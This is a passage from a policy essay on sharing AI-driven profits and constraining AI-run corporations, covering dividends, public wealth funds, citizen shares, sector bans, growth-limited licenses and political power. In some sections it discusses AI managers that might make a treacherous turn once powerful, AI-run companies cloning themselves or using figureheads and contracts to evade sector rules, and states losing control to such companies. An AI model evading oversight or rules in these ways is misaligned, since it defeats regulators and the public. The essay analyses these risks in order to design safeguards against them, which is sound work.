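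The calculation changes if automation turns wages into profit. American employers pay roughly $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If half of that became profit, total profit would rise to $11.5 trillion, and a 30% tax on all of it would fund a payment of about $12,800 per adult. But people would have lost $7.5 trillion in pay, or about $27,800 per adult, so the payment would replace less than half the loss. Replacing all of it would take a 65% tax. Economic growth would reduce the tax rate needed, and lower prices would let each dollar buy more.

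The payment could also rise and fall with the profit. On May 12, 2026, South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed a "citizen dividend" from taxes on the AI boom, which had brought huge profits to chipmakers such as Samsung. The main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day, then partly recovered after Kim explained that the money would come from excess tax revenue, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026) reported that the presidential office called the idea Kim's personal view. DW describes a separate government plan to put extra tax revenue from chips into a "Future Response Fund", which would finance national investment projects and support for younger generations without giving every citizen a share.

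### What happened when people received cash

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from a state fund built up from oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found that the dividend had no overall effect on the share of people with jobs but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points.

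A trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, tested much larger payments. It randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In results published in 2024, people who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce than the control group, and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower, or about 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received.

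Jones and Marinescu offer one explanation for the difference. Some Alaskans may work less because of the dividend, but everyone's extra spending creates jobs in local shops and restaurants. The OpenResearch trial could not detect this effect, because 1,000 people spread over two states don't change the demand for workers in any town.

Neither result is a good guide to an economy with few jobs. If AI-run companies supplied most goods, extra spending would buy more of their output without creating many jobs, so the effect that may have kept employment steady in Alaska would be much weaker. The people in the trial also knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to stay employed. And both studies measured whether people gave up work they could have had. When there is no work to give up, the traditional objection that a basic income discourages work mostly disappears,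 but people then depend on the payment for everything.

Alaska also shows that a government can cut such payments. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like other spending. Politicians have since fought over the amount every year, and in 2022 it reached $3,284. Most Alaskans could absorb the 2016 cut because they or someone in their family had a job. The same veto would have cut the total income of people who had only the dividend to live on by about half.

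### Public wealth funds and how they vote

A public wealth fund owns shares on behalf of the population. It can pay the returns directly to residents, as Alaska's does, or use them to support the government's budget, as Norway's does. Its shares can also give the public a say in how companies are run.

Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion and owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. The branch of the central bank that manages it votes at around 11,000 shareholder meetings a year. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting and gives its reasons when it votes against a company's board, which it does on about one resolution in 20. Norwegians influence these votes only indirectly, by electing a parliament that supervises the finance ministry, which gives the central bank its instructions.

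Norway's method gives a country a public voice in thousands of companies but very little power to overrule any of them. Its sovereign wealth fund is a small shareholder in nearly all of these companies, and the fund's rules normally stop it from holding more than 10% of a company's voting shares. In November 2025 the fund voted its stake of about 1% in Tesla against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but the package passed with more than 75% of the vote.

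Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies would create a far more powerful shareholder. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

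Half of a company's shares can carry much less than half of its votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and other people hold 90 shares with one vote each. A fund that took 50 of the ordinary shares would own half the company but have only 50 of 190 votes, or 26%. To get half the votes as well, it would need half of each kind of share. Even then, it could block a resolution that needed a majority but not pass one alone.

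The promised income is also uncertain. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 for each person in the country. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call. Large American companies typically pay annual dividends of 1% to 2% of their share price. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 a person. The fund could use its votes to press for higher dividends, but these would slow the companies' growth.

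Voting control and income can also conflict. If replacing workers would raise annual profit by $10 billion and the commission blocked the plan, the public would give up its half of the gain. People who relied on the dividend might want the commission to approve it. A government that owned half of an AI company would also lose money whenever its own regulators restrained that company.

The AI companies' own proposals are more modest. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents ideas that the company calls early and exploratory. They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Quartz reported that Altman first suggested to the Trump administration in 2025 that AI companies donate shares to start such a fund. OpenAI has since discussed giving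 the government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A 5% stake is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of a company's value, and paying out 5% of the stake each year would give each American about $7 annually. A 5% shareholder could question the board at the annual meeting but would almost never decide a vote.

The British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund, which he presents in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) as a way to help build AI infrastructure while sharing the wealth.

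Like Sanders's bill, these proposals would mostly not cover AI-run companies that only rent their models. A legislature that wanted a say in those companies would need a fund that also bought shares in them or accepted shares as tax payments.

### Giving shares to citizens

A government could instead give the shares to people. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels call this universal basic capital, and they argue in *Universal Basic Capital* that everyone should have an ownership stake because wages may no longer be an effective way to share prosperity. In 2026 American officials were considering both routes. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type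 of sovereign wealth fund.

These accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting them hold stakes in AI companies. The difference affects control as well as returns, because an index fund's manager normally votes its shares, so a child with an account gets a claim to the profit but no vote. Anthropic also wants to extend the accounts to adults, beginning with young people entering work and employees in the occupations most exposed to AI.

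The accounts grow slowly. A deposit of $1,000 that earned 5% a year above inflation would be worth about $2,400 after 18 years, and withdrawing 4% of that each year would provide $96. Providing $12,000 a year at the same withdrawal rate would require $300,000 per account, or $81 trillion for all American adults. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that came soon, and wants governments to start them before the disruption is visible.

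People who receive shares may also sell them or hand over the votes. In 1992 Czechoslovakia sold adults vouchers, for about a week's wages, that they could exchange for shares in around 1,500 state companies. More than 400 investment funds offered to choose shares for them and collected about 70% of the voucher points. Millions of people became owners within a year, but fund managers ended up with most of the votes. A ban on selling would keep the shares in citizens' hands, but citizens could still hand their votes to a fund, which might use an AI system to cast them.

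Citizens with small holdings would also have little reason to study a company. One remedy is to have them vote only on a few large questions. A law could require each AI-run company above a certain size to issue 20% of its shares to citizens as a separate class, and let that class veto a merger or demand a new AI manager. The other owners would still have 80% of the ordinary votes but could not outvote the citizens on those matters. A few hundred citizens chosen by lot could be paid to study each proposal, with help from independent advisers, and recommend how to vote.

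Giving citizens shares by law would make the biggest difference in a company that has no owners. Unlike a tax, it would create owners who could collect the profit and replace the AI manager.

### Is income enough?

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of Epoch AI rank ways to distribute the proceeds by how much control they give people over capital. A basic income gives the least, a sovereign wealth fund gives more, and shares that citizens own themselves give more still. They set aside how the state raises the money and consider what it should do with it once artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define to include full robotics, can take over many people's jobs. With a basic income, people can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A fund adds a shareholder's powers, which apply even where a company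 has moved out of the legislature's reach. Citizens with their own voting shares can use those powers directly, without needing the state to act for them.

Trammell and Ho accept that the order can change, because a democratic fund that used a large stake aggressively might give people more real control than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders. They also describe an option beyond ordinary ownership, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then switch off machines much as workers go on strike. They say that installing destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks, and they use the idea mainly to show how far physical control could go.

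The case for giving people cash is that they can choose how to use it. They could spend a basic income on rent, or on voting shares if they worried about losing influence. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might give people ownership of capital anyway. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widely held capital could protect everyone from a few rich owners, including people who would never buy shares for that protection. A large fund can also coordinate small savers' votes and invest in private companies that are closed to them.

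Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects human labor to lose its economic value in the long run, but has argued that people would not have to rely on companies' goodwill. In his view, the easiest way for everyone to benefit is for states to own or tax capital and use the proceeds for their citizens. States collect taxes by threatening force, which they don't need to do if they own the capital. Voters would also keep their formal power over the state.

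Christiano adds that investors depend on the law just as much. A shareholder in Paris who owns part of a factory in Ohio could not physically defend it, and relies on courts and police to uphold her title. This is a good answer to the claim that only people who control machines can keep an income. Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support the elderly. But some legal claims are stronger than others. A governor of Alaska was able to halve residents' dividend in a single year, while a government that wanted to take half of a shareholder's stock would normally have to pay for it or defend itself in court.

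Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at the UCL Policy Lab, objects that income is no substitute for agency. Hertz notes that Altman once proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5% a year to pay every American adult a dividend, but did not propose public ownership of AI infrastructure. Under such plans, Hertz argues, a small elite would keep the chips, models and platforms, while everyone else would receive enough to live on but too little to challenge those in power. Hertz also doubts that owners would agree to share their wealth once they had secured it, and warns that people whose material needs are met but who lack political power may eventually revolt.

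Hertz and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Christiano claims that a state can secure an income for its citizens without relying on companies' generosity, and Hertz does not dispute that governments have this power. Her objection applies mainly to a state that taxes companies and leaves every other decision to their owners. It applies much less to Christiano's other option, state ownership, provided that the state votes its shares and remains accountable to its citizens when it no longer needs their work or their taxes.

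Neither taxes nor national funds help countries where no large AI company operates. A worker in Kenya who loses a job to an American AI-run firm can't vote in American elections or claim an American basic income. Hertz suggests an international AI dividend fund, financed by a modest levy on the profits or computing of the largest AI and cloud companies, that would pay the countries automation hurts most. Hertz expects this to be politically difficult, and the paying countries could still stop the transfers. Shares work better across borders, because a shareholder's vote doesn't depend on citizenship. Norway has no leading AI developer, but its fund receives dividends from Microsoft and Nvidia and votes at their annual meetings.

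## Closing sectors to AI-run corporations and limiting their size

Taxes and public shareholdings change who gains from AI-run corporations, but they let the companies enter any industry. A government could collect a large tax from an AI-run company that operated the power grid and still not dare to shut the company down. A sector restriction bars a class of companies from an industry or admits them only under certain conditions.

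Arbel and colleagues mention sector bans, size limits and varied training in a single sentence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest human oversight, limits on AI autonomy in specific domains, and limits on the assets AI systems can own and the markets they can join. Neither paper specifies which sectors to close or what the rules would be.

### From a ban to a register entry

The options run from strict to mild:

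| Rule | What it would stop | What it would still allow | Who suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI-run companies in the sector | An AI-run company selling electricity | A human-run company that follows AI advice | Arbel and colleagues |
| Bar on owning the sector's assets | An AI-run company buying a power station | Managing the power station for a fee | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Required human decision-maker | An AI system cutting off a customer by itself | A person who approves every recommendation | Kulveit and colleagues |
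| License with a size limit that rises with a good record | A new company taking on a million customers in its first year | Many small companies with the same AI manager | Arbel and colleagues |
| Registration only | An AI-run company with no traceable owner | Almost everything else | Arbel and colleagues, as a narrower version of their mandate |

To close a sector completely to AI-run companies, a country would have to ban them both from operating in it and from owning its assets. If it only banned AI-run farms, an AI-run company could still buy farmland and rent it to human farmers. If it only banned AI-run companies from owning farmland, one could still manage the land of 1,000 human owners.

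A rule that requires a human decision-maker becomes less effective as that person has more decisions to make. Someone who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The law could instead reserve a short list of decisions for people, such as disconnecting customers, closing a plant or raising prices by more than 5%, and leave the rest to the AI system.

Some legislators want to go further and ban AI managers in every sector. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474*, a 2026 bill that has not become law, would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. But a company could get around it as easily as it could the Ohio bill, by appointing a human figurehead.

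The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a June draft, combines several of the milder rules. It would create an "artificial intelligence company" with a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. The company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to file a reasonably detailed statement of its purpose and would have legal power to act only within that statement. An owner who let the company do other business, and knew or should have known it, could be personally liable. The state could also suspend or dissolve the company.

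At first these companies could operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. A committee could exempt them from some licensing rules, but only if the agency responsible for those rules agreed. An electricity regulator, for example, could still require its usual license.

The owner could change the company's stated purpose at any time by filing an amendment, which weakens the limit on purpose. During the trial, though, the company would also have to stay within the application the committee had approved. If a later law kept this type of company but dropped the committee, a freight company could become an electricity company by filing an amendment. The draft also forbids one AI company to own another, but it would let an ordinary LLC own one, so an AI company could perhaps own another through an LLC. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by November 19, according to *Delaware wants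 to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

### Choosing which sectors to close

Four tests help to identify the sectors where an AI-run company would be most dangerous.

The first question is whether people could reverse the harm. If an AI-run shop fails, another shop can take over the premises, but a long national blackout would kill people. The second is whether the sector has the power to coerce people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state whose AI-powered security forces could predict and prevent unrest would no longer have to fear protest. The third is whether everyone depends on the sector and has no quick substitute. The last is whether controlling the sector would help a company escape other rules. A company that ran the payment system could delay a court's seizure of its own money.

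| Sector | Is harm hard to reverse? | Coercive power? | Does everyone depend on it? | Would it help a company escape other rules? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban on operating and owning |
| Electricity | Yes for the grid, less so for billing | Some, through disconnection | Yes | Yes, because the state could not safely close it | Ban on operating and owning |
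| Finance | Sometimes | Some, through frozen accounts | Yes, for payments and deposits | Yes | Ban for payments and deposits, licenses for the rest |
| News media | Sometimes | No | No, if there are many outlets | Yes, by influencing voters | Size limit |
| Farmland | Yes, if owners won't sell | Little | Yes for food, but not for any one farm | Little | Limit on ownership |
| Retail | Rarely | No | Rarely | Little | Registration |

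Defense meets every test, but the sector needs a careful definition. A company that bakes bread for an army base does not need the same rule as one that makes missiles or chooses targets. The ban applies only to AI-run companies, so a human-run company could still build weapons that use AI.

Electricity retailers buy power and sell it to households, and many own no power stations or cables. In 2021 and 2022, 28 British suppliers failed when wholesale prices soared. The National Audit Office put the cost to customers at £2.7 billion, but regulators moved the customers to other suppliers and their power stayed on. This suggests that a milder rule could apply to a retailer that only sends bills. The case for a milder rule is weaker if the retailer can switch its customers' equipment on and off. A retailer that controlled a million car chargers of 7 kilowatts each could add or remove 7 gigawatts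 of demand, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

News media are hard to restrict because the same rule that limits an AI-run company's influence could let a government silence its critics. In the United States, a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. A size limit is safer if it applies regardless of what an outlet publishes. Congress set such a limit in 2004, when it capped the reach of one owner's television stations at 39% of American households.

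AI-run companies could outbid people for farmland, which is in fixed supply. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition for land, energy and raw materials. Limiting AI-run companies' ownership of farmland addresses the problem better than banning them from farming, since a company that only drives tractors for a human owner doesn't take any land away from people.

The tests can also give different results for companies in the same sector. An AI-run grocer with 1% of the market needs little regulation beyond a register entry, but one that sells most of a country's food provides a service that everyone depends on. A legislature could therefore set a threshold, such as 10% of a national market, above which the stricter rules apply in any sector.

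Sector restrictions protect particular industries more than they limit AI-run companies' share of the economy. If the closed sectors held 30% of all assets, these companies could still acquire the other 70%.

### Licenses that grow with a good record

A license with a rising size limit would let a company start small and expand as it showed it could behave well. Such a license also fits the theory behind the A-corp, which relies on AI managers having something to lose. A fine takes money the company already has, while lowering its size limit also takes away future growth.

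The limit has to rise slowly to restrain growth. Suppose a new company may hold $10 million in assets, and the limit doubles after every two years without a serious breach. The limit would rise by about 41% a year, so it would never restrain a company that started at $10 million and grew by 20% a year. It would only stop companies that tried to grow faster by raising money or buying rivals. If the limit doubled every five years instead, it would rise by about 15% a year, and the same company would need 35 years to reach $1 billion rather than about 25.

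A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose half of all AI managers are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. A careful manager has a 97% chance of getting through three years without a breach (0.99³), and a careless one has a 73% chance (0.9³). So among companies with three clean years, the share with careless managers is

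0.73 / (0.73 + 0.97) ≈ 43%

Three clean years have reduced the probability that the manager is careless from 50% to only 43%, and ten would reduce it to 28%.

Regulators could learn faster by combining the records of companies that use the same model with similar instructions. If ten of these companies had three clean years each, regulators would have 30 years of evidence, and the chance that their shared manager was careless would fall to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the managers are equally careful and that a breach at one company doesn't make a breach at another more likely.

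Even a long record can't rule out a treacherous turn once the manager has much more power. The record may also belong to earlier managers. If a company replaces its AI model every six months, a ten-year record covers 20 models. The regulator could respond by freezing the size limit for a year or two after each replacement. It could also set a maximum size that applies regardless of a company's record, based on how large a company the country could close without serious harm.

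Limits on individual companies don't limit their combined size. A thousand companies with $10 million each would hold $10 billion. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could avoid accountability by cloning themselves. Each clone could also have its own size limit. As with a profit tax, the regulator would have to combine the sizes of companies with the same owner or AI manager. It could also cap the total, for example by letting AI-run companies serve no more than 20% of a sector's customers and auctioning shares of that 20%.

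The public would need to see the records too, or a regulator that wanted to attract business could quietly overlook breaches. Delaware's draft would instead require companies to keep detailed records for the state but exempt those records from public disclosure.

### Variety in how developers train models

A legislature would require variety in training to try to prevent what Arbel and colleagues call a monoculture of AI goals. Companies whose models were trained the same way could fail together. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data, and in post-training, developers shape how it behaves.

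Using a variety of AI models makes it much less likely that all the AI-run companies in a sector fail at once, but more likely that at least one fails. Suppose five such companies supply a city's electricity, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If they all use one model and always fail together, the chance of losing all five is 2%. If their failures are completely independent, that chance falls to 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one fails rises from 2% to 9.6%.

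That tradeoff makes sense for electricity if the remaining companies can cover for the one that fails. In a sector where one failure could be catastrophic, such as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, it would be better for every company to use the safest model available, or for the sector to exclude AI managers altogether. Requiring variety could also make each company less safe if one training method were clearly better than the rest.

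Real failures would fall between these two extremes, because developers use much of the same public text and many of the same methods. Models from different companies may therefore still be similar, so a regulator could give them the same few thousand difficult cases and check whether they make the same mistakes. A simpler rule would bar any one model from running more than a third of a sector's capacity. That would be easy to check, though it would do more to ensure a variety of suppliers than a variety of goals.

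Variety among models also makes good track records harder to establish. Ten companies running ten different models can't combine their records, so the regulator would have to wait longer before trusting any of them.

### How earlier restrictions fared

Governments have long restricted who may own or run certain businesses. Their experience suggests that such rules can last, but that companies keep finding gaps in the definitions.

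The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 stopped most American companies that owned banks from also owning other kinds of business. At first it covered only companies with two or more banks, so conglomerates could buy one bank each until Congress extended the law to them in 1970. The law then defined a bank as a business that both took deposits customers could withdraw on demand and made commercial loans, so companies such as Sears bought banks that did only one of the two. The Federal Reserve tried to widen the definition, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Fed had exceeded its authority. Congress closed this gap in 1987 but let existing owners keep their banks.

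The separation has largely survived, but the first repair took 14 years. In the earlier example, AI-run companies growing by 20% a year went from a tenth of all assets to half in about that time. The exemption for existing owners also suggests that a legislature should close a sector before AI-run companies enter it, because removing them later would be much harder.

Many American states bar companies without physician owners from practicing medicine. Investors get around this with a management company. A doctor owns the practice on paper, while the management company supplies the premises, staff and billing for a fee, and often has the right to choose the next owner. A 2025 Oregon law limits management companies' ownership of the practices and their power over matters such as hiring doctors and setting prices.

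Most states also stop people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms. Arizona dropped its rule in 2021 and has since licensed more than 100 firms with outside owners. Each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. A state can therefore replace an ownership ban with a license and a named person responsible for compliance.

State bans on corporate farming have done worse in court. A federal appeals court struck down South Dakota's ban in 2003 and Nebraska's in 2006 because both discriminated against people from other states. Nebraska had exempted family companies if a family member lived on the farm or worked there every day, which in practice favored Nebraskans. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that North Dakota could not deny its family-farm exception to families from other states. A state that closed farmland to AI-run companies would have a better chance in court if the rule depended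 only on how a company made its decisions, not on where its owners lived.

Limits on foreign ownership offer the most useful test of control. Foreigners may hold no more than 25% of the votes in an American airline, and American citizens must actually control it. Virgin America's shareholdings met the limit, but in 2006 the Department of Transportation provisionally refused it permission to fly after examining its loans, brand license and other links to Richard Branson's Virgin Group. The airline got permission in 2007 only after it had changed those arrangements and agreed to replace its chief executive.

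Owners can comply with a sector restriction by changing their official status, without giving up control. Rupert Murdoch, an Australian, became an American citizen in 1985, which allowed him to buy American television stations. An AI-run company could similarly appoint a human manager, and the appointment would be much easier to reverse than a change of citizenship.

Some of the newest restrictions apply to AI itself. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars any person or company from offering therapy unless a licensed human professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically, or write a treatment plan without their review and approval. The law restricts a task as well as a type of company, so a company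 could not avoid it by changing its manager's title.

The act has limits. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so a chatbot company might try to relabel its product. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, so the total could be trivial or run to millions of dollars, depending on how the state counts violations. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, questioned how well the ban would work. Officials act on complaints, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, and a user who likes an illegal chatbot is unlikely to complain. But the law had some effect on companies that wanted to comply. The provider Ash Therapy blocked users in Illinois while it waited for the rules to be clarified.

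Other states followed in April 2026. Maine restricted the use of AI in clinical mental health decisions, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States State Legislation*. Delaware barred nonhuman entities from holding licenses as doctors or nurses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Delaware has therefore closed some professions to AI while its officials prepare to let AI agents manage companies.

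### A logistics company and an electricity retailer

Suppose a country bars AI-run companies from owning or managing any electricity retailer that can control household equipment. An AI-run logistics company wants to buy such a retailer, which has two million customers and an annual profit of $40 million. The company runs warehouses and electric trucks, and it could save money by charging the trucks when power is cheap.

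A retailer's AI manager signs an offer for shares in an electricity company. The retailer's bank checks the signature against the public register, which shows that the manager has permissions for freight and warehousing but not electricity, so the transaction fails.

The sector limit works only if the state writes it. In the A-corp proposal, permissions mainly record what a company lets its own agents do, and a company that could give itself permission to enter the electricity sector would not really be restricted. The software also needs data on what an acquisition target does. If the logistics company tried to buy a holding company that owned the retailer, checking only the holding company's name might miss the connection.

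The logistics company then tries a contract. Three people set up a company that buys the retailer with borrowed money, and they become its directors. They hire the logistics company as an adviser, but its AI system sets the prices, buys the power, decides which customers to disconnect and controls the car chargers. The directors approve the system's decisions once a month. The logistics company receives $38 million of the $40 million profit as a fee, and the directors would have to pay $300 million to end the contract early.

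This time the arrangement passes every check in the register. A freight company may sell advice, and a human-run retailer may buy it. The ownership ban doesn't apply because the freight company owns no shares. The retailer also has human decision-makers, at least on paper.

A control test like the one for airlines would catch this arrangement. It would treat anyone who can direct a retailer's main decisions as its controller, whether through shares, contracts, loans or software, and require every controller to be eligible for the sector. The regulator would ask who sets the prices, who gets the profit, and whether the retailer could end the contract and still buy power the next morning. By all three measures, the logistics company controls the retailer here.

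The regulator also has to find out about the contract. A rule could require retailers to file any agreement that covers prices, power purchases or disconnections, along with its fees and cancellation terms. The European Union already requires banks and other financial companies to plan how they would stop using suppliers of critical technology. A similar plan for the electricity retailer would need to include people who could run the business for a few weeks, because canceling an illegal contract would otherwise put its customers at risk.

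The logistics company could respond by splitting the work. One AI-run company could advise on prices, another could buy the power and a third could control the chargers, so that none of them appeared to direct the retailer. The regulator would then have to assess the contracts together. The retailer would fail the test if AI-run companies made nearly all its important decisions, even if no single supplier controlled it.

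A retailer could also rent an AI model directly from a developer and follow all its recommendations. The retailer would then be AI-run in practice, even though no outside AI-run company was involved. Catching this requires a rule about decisions, like the one in Illinois, and checks on whether the directors understand what they approve. The rule should not apply to a retailer that uses AI to forecast demand but has its own staff choose the prices.

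### What closing a sector would cost

The most direct cost of closing a sector to AI-run corporations is higher prices. Suppose a household pays $1,500 a year for electricity, and $150 of that covers the retailer's own running costs. If an AI-run retailer could cut those costs by a third and passed on the saving, keeping it out would cost the household $50 a year. For 100 million households, that comes to $5 billion a year.

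Defenders of a ban can treat this cost as insurance. If the ban removed a 1% annual chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year and just break even. If it only halved that chance, the disaster would have to cost $1 trillion for the ban to break even. Nobody knows the real probability, so this calculation can't settle whether a ban is worthwhile, but it shows why the case for one is much stronger for a power grid than for a shoe shop. The ban would cost less if human-run retailers could get most of the savings by using AI as a tool.

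A ban also protects the companies and professionals already in the sector. The stated purposes of Illinois's ban on AI therapy include protecting therapists' jobs as well as patients, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). People who can't find or afford a therapist bear part of the burden of this protection.

Protection can also weaken an industry. Since 1920, the Jones Act has reserved shipping between American ports for ships that Americans built, own and crew. American-built cargo ships now cost several times as much as foreign ones, and fewer than 100 large ocean-going ships remain in the protected fleet. A ban on AI-run companies would do less damage if it let new human-run companies enter freely and expired after, say, five years unless the legislature renewed it. But an expiry date would give AI-run companies a regular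 chance to lobby for entry.

Some critics think bans would fail altogether. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that if the United States doesn't offer AI-run companies a legal home, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Both have an interest in the outcome, since John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading Delaware's project with industry, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official in charge of company registrations. Their plan still excludes banking, so they accept that some sectors can stay closed.

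Their warning applies more to some sectors than others. A company that trades shares or writes news can serve customers from abroad, but a farm can't leave the country, and a power station must connect to the local grid. In sectors tied to a place, the government can enforce the rule with inspectors and local licenses wherever the company is registered. In other sectors, it would have to restrict sales from abroad to its residents, which is harder.

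Argentina's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators that there is no reason to think nonhuman companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). That may prove true of an average company in an average year, but a defender of sector bans can still worry about rare failures, or about a perfectly safe company that nobody can overrule. For example, an AI-run grid operator would be very hard to close even if it had fewer blackouts than its human-run predecessor.

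The most serious drawback of these restrictions may be that countries adopting them fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people had the least power. They add that the more value a restriction gives up, the more companies gain by evading it, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

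This is a strong argument against closing most of the economy, but a much weaker one against closing a few sectors. A country that kept people in charge of its power grid, payment system and weapons makers could still let AI-run companies compete in software, freight and retail, where most of the gains might be. Defense is the hardest case, because a rival's AI-run arms makers might produce better weapons faster. But a government that let AI-run companies make its weapons could come to depend on them for protection, which would make it hard to enforce any rule against them.

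## Keeping the political power to tax and restrict

Taxes, public shareholdings and sector restrictions all need a legislature that can pass laws AI-run corporations oppose, and officials who will enforce them. Arbel and colleagues assume that both will exist because people will still vote, and add that governments already have well-understood tools for reducing inequality. But voting gives people control only if election winners can do what they promised, and AI-run corporations could make that harder without taking away anyone's vote or changing the constitution.

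### How people could keep the vote but lose control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's dependence on its people may do more than elections to keep it attentive to them. People pay most of the taxes, staff government offices, police the streets and fight wars. A government that got most of its revenue from AI-run companies would need productive citizens less. If AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, the government would no longer have to worry about people refusing its orders.

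Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A good school serves the state's interests partly because its pupils will later pay more tax. If AI did the work, the school would no longer pay for itself, and people would have to rely entirely on their ability to vote or revolt.

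AI-run companies could also weaken a state's ability to tax and restrict them, possibly without breaking any law. They could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, and officials could come to depend on their systems to run public services. If a few companies provided much of a state's revenue, a threat to move abroad might stop a tax increase.

Payments to citizens could make them more dependent on the government. If a family gets $30,000 of its $32,000 income from the government, the government can threaten to stop the payments, while the family pays almost no tax that it could withhold in protest. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people who have lost their economic power have to trust the state more just as the state has less reason to listen to them. Giving citizens their own shares would reduce this dependence.

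Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. Elections might continue as normal, and voters could replace these politicians, but their successors might use the same systems and get the same advice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees with most of this but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks during the 2012 presidential campaign about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, and that this influence depends on what they could do if the state ignored them, such as strike, rebel or stop turning up for work.

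The 47% who paid no income tax are good evidence that a person doesn't have to pay it to have political rights. They are weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs most of its people, because many of the 47% worked and paid other taxes, and the rest had relatives who did. Mowshowitz's version of the argument is also more pessimistic, because it says people's influence depends on their work and the threat of revolt, which would mean no tax could preserve it. A government could preserve influence that depended mainly on taxes by continuing to tax everyone a little.

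### What happened in oil states

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in rentier states, which get much of their revenue from a source other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that oil money let a government grow without taxing its citizens, which left it freer to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old American slogan.

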